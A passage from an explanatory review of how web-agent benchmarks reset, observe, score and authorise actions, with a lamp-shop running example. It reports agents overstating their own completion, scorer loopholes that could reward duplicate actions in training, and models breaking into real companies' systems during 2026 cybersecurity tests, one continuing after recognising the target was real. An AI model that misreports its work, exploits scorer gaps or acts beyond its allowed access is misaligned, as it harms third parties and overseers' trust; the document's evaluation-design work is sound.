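| WebArena | 0.116 → 0.258 (2.2×) | 2,103 → 464 (4.5×) | 6,757 → 13 (516×) |
| VisualWebArena, main text | 0.179 → 1.109 (6.2×) | 1,745 → 190 (9.2×) | 6,504 → 13 (504×) |
| VisualWebArena, appendix | 0.220 → 0.936 (4.3×) | 329 → 188 (1.7×) | 4,879 → 13 (390×) |
| OSWorld | 0.291 → 0.895 (3.1×) | 2,654 → 837 (3.2×) | 63 → 29 (2.2×) |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 6.2, 9.2 and 504 times, but the appendix gives smaller figures and labels them "exact". Tests with 4 and 16 environments gave throughput gains of 4.3 and 3.5 times, closer to the appendix than to the main text. The appendix also has an inconsistency, because it reports that eight environments finished in 9.1 seconds, which is 0.88 per second, not 0.22. The WebArena results are more consistent, with throughput gains between 2.1 and 2.5 times at all three sizes.

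Copy-on-write mainly saves storage and copying time, while sharing programs accounts for most of the memory savings. In a test with eight environments, copy-on-write alone reduced the web applications' memory use from 15,560 to 13,882 MiB, and sharing the programs as well reduced it to 3,261 MiB. Creating a capsule for a 3.6 GB shopping database took 0.07 seconds with copy-on-write and 5.48 seconds without it.

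Resets were 5.5 times as fast on WebArena's GitLab site but only 1.03 times as fast on its shopping site. Sharing programs avoids restarting them, which saves little time if start-up was only a small part of the original reset. Restoring more than the database also adds time, increasing a reset from 1.9 to 3.0 seconds on one WebArena task.

#### Whether the shared environments behave the same

The savings from CUA-Sandbox are useful only if agents face the same tasks in it as in Docker. Yan and colleagues ran four models on the three benchmarks in both environments, and success rates were higher with CUA-Sandbox in all twelve comparisons. For example, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 22.43% with CUA-Sandbox and 21.89% with Docker on WebArena, and 70.62% with CUA-Sandbox and 67.29% with Docker on OSWorld. Yan and colleagues conclude that sharing preserves performance.

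The scores are hard to describe as unchanged. CUA-Sandbox scored higher than Docker in all twelve comparisons, which would happen about once in 4,096 times if the two environments were equivalent and the comparisons independent. One model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 24.40% to 34.39%. Yan and colleagues count unresolved environment and browser errors as failed tasks, so Docker may have scored lower because it had more of these errors. They do not test this explanation, and state left over in the shared programs could also have made some tasks easier.

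The training experiment is more reassuring. One model was trained from the same starting point in CUA-Sandbox and in Docker, and both versions were evaluated in the same way. Their final scores were 13.05% with CUA-Sandbox and 12.93% with Docker on WebArena, 27.03% with both on VisualWebArena, and 26.04% and 25.48% respectively on OSWorld.

Isolation between the environments depends on what Yan and colleagues call a resource contract, a list of all the databases, files, sessions and other changeable resources that a group of tasks uses. Only resources on this list get their own private version in the capsule, apart from some file changes that a general copy-on-write layer catches. If the system cannot separate a listed resource safely, it gives the environment a private copy of the program instead. However, if the shop's server counts uses of a voucher in a variable in its own memory, and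 nobody has listed that variable, all runs on a shared server increase the same counter. Separate containers would give each run its own counter without needing a list.

The paper illustrates the method with two environments, A and B, that use the same shop. When A adds a product to its cart, B's cart does not change, and a reset empties only A's cart. Yan and colleagues did not record this example from a real run, and they write that the system still needs tests with more varied state changes.

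### Checkpoints within a run

Sometimes an experimenter wants to restore an environment's state from the middle of a run. If a container crashes at step 40, for example, starting again wastes the first 39 steps. *Belayer* describes a system that saves checkpoints from which the run can continue. Each checkpoint must contain the container's files, its running processes, and the model's context (the text of everything the agent has seen and done so far), all from the same moment.

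Restoring the database and the model's context to different moments would mislead the agent. Suppose the database returns to its state before the lamp order, but the context still includes the confirmation page. The agent concludes that its work is done and stops, and the scorer finds no order. If instead the database contains the order but the context doesn't, the agent searches for the lamp and finds it sold out.

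*Belayer* avoids this by taking a checkpoint only after an action has finished. The system pauses all processes in the container, then saves the changed files, followed by the processes' memory. It links the two to the model's context and marks the checkpoint as ready only if it has saved both. To recover, it deletes the failed container, creates a new one from the original image, adds the saved files and then resumes the processes. The model generates new actions from the restored context. Repeating the old ones would be risky because the last action may have taken effect before the crash.

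Saving memory and files takes time, but the environment is idle anyway while the model writes its next response. The system starts a checkpoint when

p · C ≥ O

where *p* is the probability that the next step fails, *C* is the time needed to redo all unsaved work, and *O* is the expected delay if the checkpoint takes longer than the model's response. With a failure probability of 1% and five minutes of unsaved work, a checkpoint is worth an expected delay of up to three seconds.

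In a test with a 1% chance of failure at each step, restarting failed runs from the beginning increased the total time by 48.7%, while recovering them from checkpoints increased it by 1.5%. Another test interrupted short, artificial sequences of six actions at 593 random moments. All of them recovered with the same files and memory as an uninterrupted sequence, 530 from a checkpoint and 63 by starting again. The slowdown from checkpointing depends heavily on storage. Checkpoints chosen by the rule above made training 2.1% slower on a solid-state disk and 21.6% slower on a hard disk. These last figures may be provisional, because their table's caption still contains the word "REDO".

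All the training workloads in *Belayer* were mathematics and software tasks. A web agent is harder to checkpoint because its browser and the shop it visits often run in separate containers with open connections between them. *Belayer* does not guarantee that a connection will recover if the checkpoint omits the program at the other end, so a web version would have to save both containers at the same moment.

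Because the guarantee excludes remote services, recovery can also repeat a purchase. If the shop charges a real card and then crashes, restoring a checkpoint from before the order makes the lamp available again. The agent correctly orders it again, and the payment company charges the card a second time.

### The methods on the lamp shop

The table assumes that the agent in run A has bought the lamp and that the payment and mail servers belong to other companies. The figures come from different machines and tasks, so they indicate only the approximate scale of the resources needed.

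| Method | The lamp and the order in the shop | The charge and the email | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt container (WebArena) | restored, if all the shop's data are inside the container | remain | a few seconds to a minute; 6.8 GiB of storage for the shop |
| Machine snapshot (OSWorld) | restored, if the shop runs inside the machine | remain | about 21 seconds; 2.6 GiB of memory |
| Inverse operations (WorkArena) | restored only where the teardown function has an exact inverse | remain; a refund and a second email are possible | a few requests, but new code for each kind of task |
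| Copy-on-write container (WebServ) | restored, if all the shop's data are inside the container | remain | 1.8 seconds; 28 MiB of storage and 1.7 GiB of memory |
| Private state over shared programs (CUA-Sandbox) | restored for the resources in the contract | remain | about 3 seconds; 13 MiB of storage and 0.5 GiB of memory |
| Checkpoint within a run (*Belayer*) | returned to the last saved step, which may be after the purchase | remain; repeating the order can repeat both | 2% to 22% more training time, depending on the disk |

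## What the agent sees and what the scorer sees

Each of these methods can put the lamp back in stock, but the agent never reads the stock from the database. It sees only the observable surface, the part of the environment's state that reaches it through the browser. The scorer has a separate view and can judge a run only by what that view contains.

An observation comes about in two stages. The shop's server and the browser turn the state *s* into a page, *d(s)*, and the environment's software then turns the page into a description:

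O(s) = g(d(s))

The shop's programmers determine *d*, and the experimenter chooses *g*. Changing *g* does not alter the database, the instruction or the reward, but it does change the task, because the agent must choose its actions based on different information.

### Different server states behind the same page

Suppose the agent clicks the order button and the browser shows a confirmation page. In state *s*, the database contains the order. In state *s′*, the server sent the same page but failed to store the order. The two observations are identical, so for any check *f* that reads only the page,

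f(O(s)) = f(O(s′))

Nothing on the page distinguishes the two states, so the check either passes both runs or fails both, and is wrong about one of them. A stricter text comparison or a more capable model would not help.

For the same reason, an evaluator cannot confirm a reset by looking at a page, as the identical home pages of runs A and B showed. Opening more pages, such as the checkout and the order history, rules out some wrong states, but no page shows a stock job still in the queue.

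Yin and colleagues built false confirmations into BreakingWeb. In 504 of the 3,114 runs that six text-reading agents made on altered websites, a request appeared to succeed but left the server unchanged. The agents failed 70% of these runs. In one of them, Gemini-3.1-Pro submitted a product return, received the forged success response and ended the run at step 5 without checking the order's status. A scorer that read only the last page could also have concluded that the return went through.

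### Four descriptions of one page

Web agents usually receive one of four kinds of description, or a combination of them.

| Description | What the agent receives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | an image, often only of the part of the page in the window | the addresses behind links, anything outside the window, labels meant for software |
| Raw page structure (HTML) | every element, including scripts and hidden text | the visible layout, and text typed into a form since the page loaded |
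| Accessibility tree | the role, name and condition of each element, such as a button called "Add to cart" | layout and colour, and whatever the site's programmers failed to label |
| Filtered summary | visible text and a list of the elements that the agent can use | layout, and whatever the filter wrongly discards |

Suppose the lamp's page shows a crossed-out old price of $40 next to a new price of $25, and the task is to order the lamp only if it costs less than $30. A screenshot shows which price is valid. A text description may include both prices without showing that the first is crossed out, so the agent has to guess or open another page. If the lamp is sold out, the text description may be more useful, because it can mark the order button as disabled, while a greyed-out button may still look usable in a screenshot.

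WebServ, whose copy-on-write containers the previous section described, also produces filtered summaries. It removes scripts, styling and invisible elements, and collapses page containers that only wrap other containers. It then marks an enabled element as clickable if it is a button or link, has code that responds to clicks, or turns the mouse pointer into a hand. It gives each usable element a readable identifier and includes the current contents of every form field in the summary. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the text loses the layout, so a grid of products becomes a flat list.

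A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Information the agent doesn't need still counts toward that limit, so long pages use it up quickly. The text interface in BreakingWeb limits the input to 26,000 tokens (short pieces of text). When a run exceeds the limit, the software drops the oldest steps and inserts a short summary of facts. A delivery date that the agent read at step 3 may therefore be missing from its input at step 30, even though the website hasn't changed.

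### How the description changes the score

BreakingWeb offers two interfaces to the same websites, tasks and scorer. One provides a filtered accessibility tree, the page's address and any error message, and the other provides only a screenshot. On the unaltered websites, each model's pass rate was 21 to 51 percentage points lower with screenshots than with text. GPT-5.4, for example, passed about 61% of tasks with text and 10% with screenshots.

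The comparison does not isolate the effect of the description, because the screenshot agents also had to click by coordinates and ran on a different software library. Screenshots alone can be enough for many web tasks. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 69.6% success rate on WebArena for an agent that sees only screenshots. The agent uses a separate model to turn a phrase such as "blue submit button" into coordinates, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in clicking the right spot.

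Lu and colleagues tested a narrower change by removing WebServ's marks for clickable elements and giving every element an identifier, so the model could no longer tell a button from plain text by its label. The table shows success rates in percent with and without these cues. CMS is the site for managing an online shop.

| Model | Shopping | CMS | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.0 → 13.3 | 28.6 → 8.6 | 43.3 → 23.3 |
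| GPT-5 | 35.6 → 28.9 | 57.1 → 37.1 | 53.3 → 40.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 42.2 → 31.1 | 48.6 → 34.3 | 50.0 → 33.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40.0 → 37.8 | 62.9 → 34.3 | 50.0 → 53.3 |

The percentages are out of 45 shopping tasks, 35 CMS tasks and 30 GitLab tasks. GPT-4o therefore solved 32 of 110 tasks with the cues and 16 without them, on the same websites. The one improvement in the table, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on GitLab, is a single task. Adding a screenshot to the text had much less effect. For the two Claude models that Lu and colleagues tested, it changed the result by at most two tasks per site, sometimes for the worse.

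Lu and colleagues also compare WebServ with WebArena's original interface, on which GPT-4o solved 10.0% of the GitLab tasks. This comparison is weaker evidence about descriptions because the original figures come from an earlier paper, and WebServ also changes how the software carries out actions and how long it waits before observing the result.

### When the software takes an observation

After a click, the software has to decide when the page is ready to describe to the agent. It can wait for a fixed time, such as one second. If the shop needs 1.2 seconds to update the cart, the agent sees an empty cart, clicks again and may end up with two lamps. A longer delay prevents this but wastes time on every fast page.

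Software can instead wait for the page-load event, which the browser sends when a new page finishes loading. Many websites are single-page applications, which replace parts of the current page without loading a new one. A click on such a site may update the cart without triggering a page-load event.

WebServ waits for the page's network requests to stop before taking an observation. It intercepts XMLHttpRequest and fetch, the two browser functions that scripts normally use for background requests, and counts the requests in progress. The count must stay at zero for a configurable period, such as 500 milliseconds. If this doesn't happen within a time limit, WebServ returns an explicit error.

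The waiting rule matters for reproducibility because response times depend on how busy the machines are. A one-second delay may be long enough when one agent uses the shop but too short when 128 environments run on the same hardware. The same action in the same server state would then produce different observations.

Content loaded in the background may still be missing after the quiet period, although Lu and colleagues say the period guarantees that it is fully rendered. A script may wait a second before it sends its first request, by which time the software has already taken the observation. Some sites receive updates over a connection that stays open, and neither of the two intercepted functions reports those. Conversely, a page that requests the current stock every 300 milliseconds never becomes quiet and always produces an error. A quiet page also does not show whether the server has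 finished its work, including whether an order has committed.

### Four kinds of evidence for a scorer

A scorer can examine the final page, the server's data, the network traffic or a record of the whole run. Andreux and colleagues describe how WebArena's original scorer combines checks of the final address, the final page's content and the agent's answer. Such checks are easy to write, but their results may depend on where the agent stops.

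BreakingWeb compares the server's data at the beginning and the end of a run. Each task lists the changes that the agent must make and those that it must not make. Yin and colleagues calculate the score as

score = Σ wₚρₚ / Σ wₚ − Σ λₙ

and limit it to the range from 0 to 1. Here ρₚ is the completed fraction of required change *p*, wₚ is its weight, and λₙ is the penalty for forbidden change *n*. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read and the agent marks four, it receives partial credit but does not pass. The scorer matches each required change to a separate record. If it only counted five newly read emails, it would also accept four invoices and an advertisement.

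A network trace is a log of the requests the browser sent and the responses it received. The record of a completed order stays in the trace even if the agent then returns to the home page, and an evaluator can rescore the trace months later without running the shop site.

A language model can also judge the record of a run. To score runs on WebVoyager's live websites, Andreux and colleagues took a majority vote of three GPT-4o judgements based on the last five screenshots. This method can handle answers in unexpected wording, but they put the error rate of evaluation by language models at 5–10%. The vote also misses anything that appeared only in earlier screenshots.

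The next table shows a simple version of each scorer applied to the lamp task. The database scorer checks for an order, the network scorer checks for an order request with a successful response, and the model scorer receives every screenshot.

| What happened | Final page | Database | Network trace | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop stored the order and the agent stopped on the confirmation page | pass | pass | pass | pass |
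| The shop stored the order, then the agent returned to the home page | wrong fail | pass | pass | pass |
| The page confirmed an order that the shop never stored | wrong pass | fail | wrong pass | wrong pass |
| The agent did nothing, but run A's order was still there | fail | wrong pass | fail | fail |

Comparing the database with its initial copy, as BreakingWeb does, corrects the last row. The server's data are the best evidence for a task that asks for a change, but they don't show whether the agent answered a question correctly. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranked the evidence for its human reviewers: environment state and task records first, then screenshots, the results of individual actions, the final answer and the agent's own notes. Reviewers could never use the notes to overrule other evidence, because agents sometimes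 recorded high completion when they had not saved a form.

### Access that only the scorer should have

To compare the lamp shop's data before and after a run, the scorer needs to read all orders, including those the agent's account can't see on the website. It also needs the correct result. An agent with the same access could look up the answer instead of finding it on the website. If the agent could also write to the database, it could create the order without using the shop.

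BreakingWeb gives the agent and the evaluator separate sets of server routes. The agent and the website's own pages use public routes, which read and change data as an ordinary shop's routes do. The evaluator uses control routes to reset a session, introduce faults, read logs and get the difference between the initial and final data. These routes require a secret that the agent never receives. The scorer checks the result against a target record that appears in neither the instruction nor the pages.

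A scorer's wider view can also explain a result by showing differences between agents that are not visible in the final database alone. Chung and colleagues use WebStep's record of each run, which includes the facts each page has revealed, to separate finding the right item from acting on it. Two small agents, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, had similar overall success rates (37.1% and 34.4%). UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% of tasks against 43.3%), but completed the task less often once it had found the item (73.9% against 78.6%).

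### How often a recorded failure is wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, July 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They shuffled the runs with a fixed random seed and took them in turn from different agents or, for OSWorld, different applications. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently judged each run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels: all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The human labels decided these cases, with a majority vote where the groups disagreed.

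| Benchmark | Runs | Scorer errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). Scorer errors accounted for 10.7% of all verdicts and broken tasks for 4.7%; the sum differs from 15.3% because of rounding. Another five runs did not contain enough evidence for a judgement.

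On WebArena, the scorer rejected an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. AssistantBench asks questions about the open web, and its broken tasks involved search engines that returned errors or required visitors to prove they were human. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields on the server, had no detected errors. This is consistent with the argument for checking server data, but 24 runs are a small sample. If a tenth of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no wrong verdicts about 8% of the time.

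The audit covers only recorded failures, so it cannot show how many recorded successes were wrong. Suppose an agent has a 60% success rate on a benchmark, and 10.7% of its failures are scorer errors. Correcting those errors would raise the success rate by about four percentage points, but correcting false successes might lower it by as much or more. The overall figure also depends on how many runs Dong and colleagues took from each benchmark, so it isn't an error rate for computer-use benchmarks in general.

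The judges often disagreed. Across the 104 runs that all four reviewed, Claude considered 7.7% of the scorer's verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 scorer errors instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

Gan and colleagues found a similar rate of scorer errors on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They reviewed every failed run in four tests of GPT-5.5 and changed 9 to 14 failures per test to successes, roughly 8% to 11% of the recorded failures. Their audit also did not review the successes, so it could not find runs wrongly scored as successes.

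Such errors can distort comparisons as well as totals. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit from 15 to 25 steps for an agent that kept notes, its original score fell from 49 tasks to 43. After human review, the scores were 58 with the shorter limit and 57 with the longer one. The longer limit had seemed harmful mainly because the scorer rejected more of the successful runs. Such rejections often occurred because an agent reached a valid result and then ended with an action the scorer did not accept.

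### Repairing WebArena's scorer

Some teams have repaired WebArena's scoring themselves. Andreux and colleagues corrected 71 tasks, including one whose reference answer was 24 orders instead of 21, and replaced text comparisons with a majority vote of five model judgements. Their agent scored 69.6% with the corrected tasks and 67.4% without them. The difference is small, but they were revising the test that measured their own agent, and their score isn't directly comparable with one from the original scorer.

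*WebArena Verified* (2025) is a revision of WebArena that covers all 812 tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and corrects faulty checks. The original scorer often accepted any answer that contained the expected text, so an agent could pass a question about the lamp's price by listing every price on the page. The new scorer compares values according to their type and treats "Jan" and "January" as the same month. The revision reduced false failures by about 11% on one baseline agent.

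ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* requires agents to return a structured answer that gives the kind of task, its outcome and any data they found. In one of its examples, an agent that was supposed to retrieve data only opened the correct page. The original scorer checked only the page, so the agent passed. The new scorer prevents this false success by also requiring the agent to identify the task as retrieval.

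*WebArena Verified* reports checking the server's state for tasks that change data, but ServiceNow's documentation describes a scorer that reads network traces, using each request's address and method and the status of the response. This scorer can detect whether the browser sent an order and the shop reported success, but not whether the database contains the order. One of BreakingWeb's forged responses would look successful in the trace.

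Comparing scores also requires checking which version produced them. *WebArena Verified* describes a smaller set of 137 difficult tasks, but ServiceNow's documentation gives 258. To identify the version, the scorer's output includes the software version number and checksums, short codes that change if the scoring program or the task data changes. This information does not ensure that others can run every task. The evaluation in *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 of the 812 tasks, because the evaluators could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require.

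## Which actions can be executed, with whose authority, and what else they change

A benchmark score also depends on what the agent was able to do. Researchers call this the agent's action space, but they use the term for three different sets of actions:

- Expressible actions are those that the interface lets the model write, such as clicking, typing or running code.
- Accepted actions are those that the servers will carry out for this agent, given its accounts, its role on each site and its network access.
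- Permitted actions are those that the task allows.

An agent can execute any action that it can express and the site accepts, even if the task doesn't permit it. Suppose the lamp customer also has an older order for a bookcase. The task of buying a lamp doesn't permit the agent to cancel that order, but the agent can do so with one click, and the shop will accept the click because the order belongs to the account. Usually no program checks actions against the instruction beforehand, so only the scorer can detect a violation after the action has been executed.

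Environments differ widely in the actions they allow an agent to take. Lu and colleagues describe WebShop, a simulated shop with a few task-specific operations such as searching and purchasing. WebAgent is at the other extreme, with the model writing Python code to drive the browser. Lu and colleagues' own system, WebServ, lets the model click, type, hover, select, navigate and manage tabs.

An agent with only a few actions can still do harm, since one click is enough to delete an account if the page has a button for it. An agent that can run code may also be able to send requests that no button on the page would send, and then only the servers' own checks limit what happens.

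### One click from three accounts

Suppose a lamp is in the cart and the model writes the same action, a click on "Place order", from three different accounts. A typical shop might respond like this:

| Account | What the shop does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | asks for an address and a card, and stores no order | 0 |
| Customer with a stored card | records the order, lowers the stock to zero, charges the card and queues the email | 1 |
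| Administrator | records an order on a customer's behalf without charging a card | 1 if the order names the agent's customer account, otherwise 0 |

The logged-in account is part of the decision process's state *s*, so the same action *a* can produce a different transition *T(s, a)* under a different account. Therefore, if a paper reports only that its agent can click and type, other researchers don't have enough information to repeat the experiment.

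Extra authority can also hide an incomplete reset. In run B the lamp was sold out, and a customer could not change that. An agent with administrator rights could change the stock from zero to one and then order the lamp. The scorer would find the order and return 1, although the agent had falsified the shop's stock record to place it.

### The action proposed and the action executed

In WebServ, the software that turns the model's output into browser operations first checks that the target still responds to input, then scrolls it into view and performs the operation. Because the software scrolls automatically, Lu and colleagues removed scrolling from the actions the model can choose. The software also retries a limited number of times and returns an error message if the retries fail. Lu and colleagues write that in many other systems an action can fail silently.

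An environment should record both the action the model proposed and the operations the software executed. If the log contains only the proposal, a click that hit a cookie banner instead of the order button looks like a purchase. A log of only the operations doesn't show whether the model clicked twice or the software retried the click. This matters when the shop stores two orders, because penalising the model for a retry it did not choose teaches it nothing useful. Automatic scrolling can also have side effects, such as loading more products or recording which items a customer has viewed.

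A useful log entry would contain:

- the model's exact output
- the element or coordinates that the software chose from it
- every attempt, including automatic scrolling and failed clicks
- the requests that the browser sent, the servers' responses and any error.

The servers can keep their own log. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates test environments for agents that operate email and other services through programming interfaces. Its mock services record every call with its parameters and outcome. The scorer uses this record together with the agent's final answer, so an agent gets no credit for sending an email it only described. The services also return random errors on 25% of calls, so a log of proposed actions alone would regularly differ from what happened.

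### What a specification of authority contains

An experimenter who wants others to repeat a run must specify the agent's authority as well as its data. OpenAI (2026), in a statement on outside security tests, lists matters that it plans to review, including the agreed scope, internet access, isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. For an agent that can buy things, the specification also needs roles, a spending limit and a rule for confirming consequential steps. The lamp task's specification could look like this:

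| Item | Entry for the lamp task | Check before the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and roles | one customer account without staff rights | the account can read its own orders, and the shop refuses to let it edit stock |
| Credentials and expiry | a login cookie that lasts two hours | the cookie outlasts the longest allowed run |
| Spending limit | $30 in total, which the test payment server enforces | a trial charge of $31 fails |
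| Reachable addresses | the shop and its test mail and payment servers | connections from the agent's machine to other addresses fail |
| Consequential steps | the agent may place one order, but a cancellation needs approval from the evaluator's program | an unapproved cancellation leaves the order as it was |

These checks can change the environment's state, so a reset should follow them.

A spending limit can be stated in the instruction or enforced by the payment server. The instruction "Spend no more than $30" defines what is permitted, but the agent can overlook it, so this limit tests whether the agent follows instructions. A payment server that refuses larger charges prevents the purchase whatever the agent does.

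Credential expiry can bias a comparison between models by making scores depend partly on response time. If a login lasts 20 minutes, a fast model may finish the task before it expires, while a slow one has to log in again or fails.

Human confirmation of an agent's actions is hard to reproduce because people decide differently, and they cannot keep up with 128 parallel runs. A program that follows a written rule gives the same answer to the same request. But a program that approves everything protects no better than letting the agent confirm its own actions.

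### Two meanings of "side effect"

In computing, a side effect is a change that an operation makes beyond the result it returns. For a web agent, this means any change outside the browser. The lamp order is a side effect in this sense, even though it is the purpose of the task. In AI safety, the term usually means a change that the task did not ask for, such as a cancelled bookcase order. Calling such a change an "unrequested side effect" avoids the ambiguity.

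The instruction alone doesn't always show which changes are unrequested. Ordering a lamp also lowers the stock count and triggers a confirmation email, which are ordinary consequences of an order even when they aren't in the instruction. A scorer can compare a run's changes with those in a correct reference run and treat any additional changes as suspect. The task's author still has to decide how to treat differences between acceptable runs, such as the choice between two delivery options at the same price.

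*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) uses two terms from program specification to describe what a scorer must check. The postcondition is that the requested records exist and have the right values. The frame condition restricts all other changes, including extra copies of a requested record.

### Checking one record or the whole database

Suppose the agent orders the lamp, opens the order history to make sure, and accidentally clicks "Cancel" beside the bookcase. The database now differs from its initial copy in four places:

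| Record | Before | After | Part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp order | none | paid | yes |
| Lamp stock | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Bookcase order | paid | cancelled | no |
| Bookcase stock | 3 | 4 | no |

A scorer that checks only whether the lamp order exists returns 1, a perfect score, even though the customer has lost the bookcase. A scorer that compares the whole database also detects the last two changes and returns 0.

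Let Δ be the collection of all changes between the initial and final databases, *P* the required changes, and *A* the changes that the scorer allows but does not require, such as new log entries. Checking only the target requires

P ⊆ Δ

while comparing the whole database requires

P ⊆ Δ ⊆ P ∪ A

The second condition rejects anything on neither list. These collections must keep duplicates, so that two identical orders count as two changes.

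The list *A* needs the same care as the exceptions in a reset test, because correct runs fail if it is too short and real damage passes if it is too long. Abrich mentions the same difficulty for τ-bench, a benchmark that compares the final database with a goal state, since some fields legitimately vary and some tasks have several valid end states. An author can instead list forbidden changes, as BreakingWeb's tasks do, or forbidden actions, as in ClawEnvKit, where a single forbidden call reduces the whole score to zero. These lists catch only damage that somebody foresaw, and few people writing a lamp task would think to include the bookcase.

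Having a language model read the record of the run is not yet a good substitute. Abrich cites AgentHorizon, a test of model judges that includes 232 runs with harmful side effects. The highest-scoring judge on those runs, GPT-5.5, identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of them.

### Gaps in the checks of AppWorld and WorkArena

AppWorld is a benchmark of simulated everyday apps that agents operate through programming interfaces instead of a browser. It grades tasks by testing how the apps' databases changed. In one task, the agent must request money through a payment app from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted existing payment requests. They then use each new request's recipient to match it to an expected share.

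Abrich found that the tests do not count the new requests. The correct run sends three. If the agent repeats the last one, a coworker receives two requests for the same debt, but matching by recipient merges them into a single entry and the run passes. In the notation above, the tests drop a duplicate from Δ.

To see how common this gap was, Abrich repeated the final write in correct runs of 48 tasks, three from each of 16 templates. In 11 templates, the repeated write added no change that the audit could count. In the other five, it added a countable change, which AppWorld's tests rejected in three templates and accepted in two. With one count check added to each of those two templates, the tests rejected all six faulty runs and still passed the six correct ones.

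Agents make this mistake without prompting. Of 249 published baseline runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated an identical call, and in six of those the database contained two identical new requests. But all 29 failed their task's tests, and the runs were on different tasks from the ones with the gap, so they don't show that duplicates have inflated any published score.

The gap could still affect training. *Explore More, Drift Less* trains on 90 AppWorld tasks, which Abrich says include the three payment tasks, and gives a reward of 1 when every test passes. If a successful run in a GRPO group contains the duplicate request, it gets the same advantage as a correct run, so the update can encourage the duplicate along with the necessary requests. Abrich did not train a model, so it is unknown whether duplicates would become more frequent.

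In WorkArena's form tasks, the scorer can miss unwanted changes to a record. It checks the requested fields in the saved record and relies on a script in the page to set a flag if any other field changes. The flag is kept in the browser, and submitting the form usually clears it by loading a new page, but the unwanted value remains on the server.

When Abrich called the scorer once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs with an extra field filled in. Technical faults had excluded another 48 planned pairs of runs. BrowserGym's scoring after every step helps only if the agent submits the form in a separate step. In a test of 12 fields with a call after each entry, the scorer detected every extra field that was filled in first. When the extra field was filled in last, the scorer detected all four drop-down menus but missed all eight text and reference fields, probably because a browser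 reports a change to a text field only when the cursor leaves it, which here happened with the click on the submit button. Keeping the flag outside the page solved the problem in all 12 cases.

Dong and colleagues found no scoring errors in 24 WorkArena runs, but they examined only runs recorded as failures. Abrich showed that the benchmark can also wrongly record successes, but not how often this happens, because Abrich designed the faulty runs after reading the scorers' code. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, although the code and evidence are public.

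### When declared and actual network access differed

Even a comparison of the whole database covers only servers whose data the scorer can read. If an agent can reach machines outside the environment, its actions there have real consequences that the score does not reflect. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that this had happened in cybersecurity tests, where they ask models to break into simulated systems.

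Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six runs, across three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines, provided by the outside company Irregular, were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew of the connection until the review.

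Other developers had used Irregular's tests too. OpenAI reports that its models, which had also been told they had no internet access, reached a real website through the same kind of misconfiguration. Its statement also covers a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the internet access was deliberate. Meta likewise blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a model internet access, in a statement carried in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. NPR (2026) reports that Meta declined to give further details of what the model did.

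Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), a Google executive says the model had identified the companies' websites as part of the test. Google also says the model stopped in each case before doing further damage. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and decided that they did not require public disclosure.

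Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a second error in one of the tests. Its engineers invented a name for the target company that they believed no real company used, but it matched an existing web domain. The match mattered only because the network was open, so models looking for the fictional company could find a real one. Irregular now recommends checking such names again before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

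In all these tests, the models could take more actions than the experimenters had declared. The false declaration also affected the models' judgement of what was permitted, since it gave them reason to treat every system they could reach as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The false declaration explains most, but not all, of what happened. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway, although in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In another, a newer model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

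Testing for an open connection is more efficient than looking for one in transcripts. Trying to connect to an outside address from the agent's own machine takes seconds and doesn't depend on a model misbehaving. By Anthropic's figures, someone who read 1,000 of the reviewed runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Irregular says the incidents usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic says that carefully validating every access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

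The same test is useful for ordinary web agents. A cloned shop may still link to the original shop's checkout, and an agent that follows the link on an open network could place a real order.

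## From a click to a completed transaction

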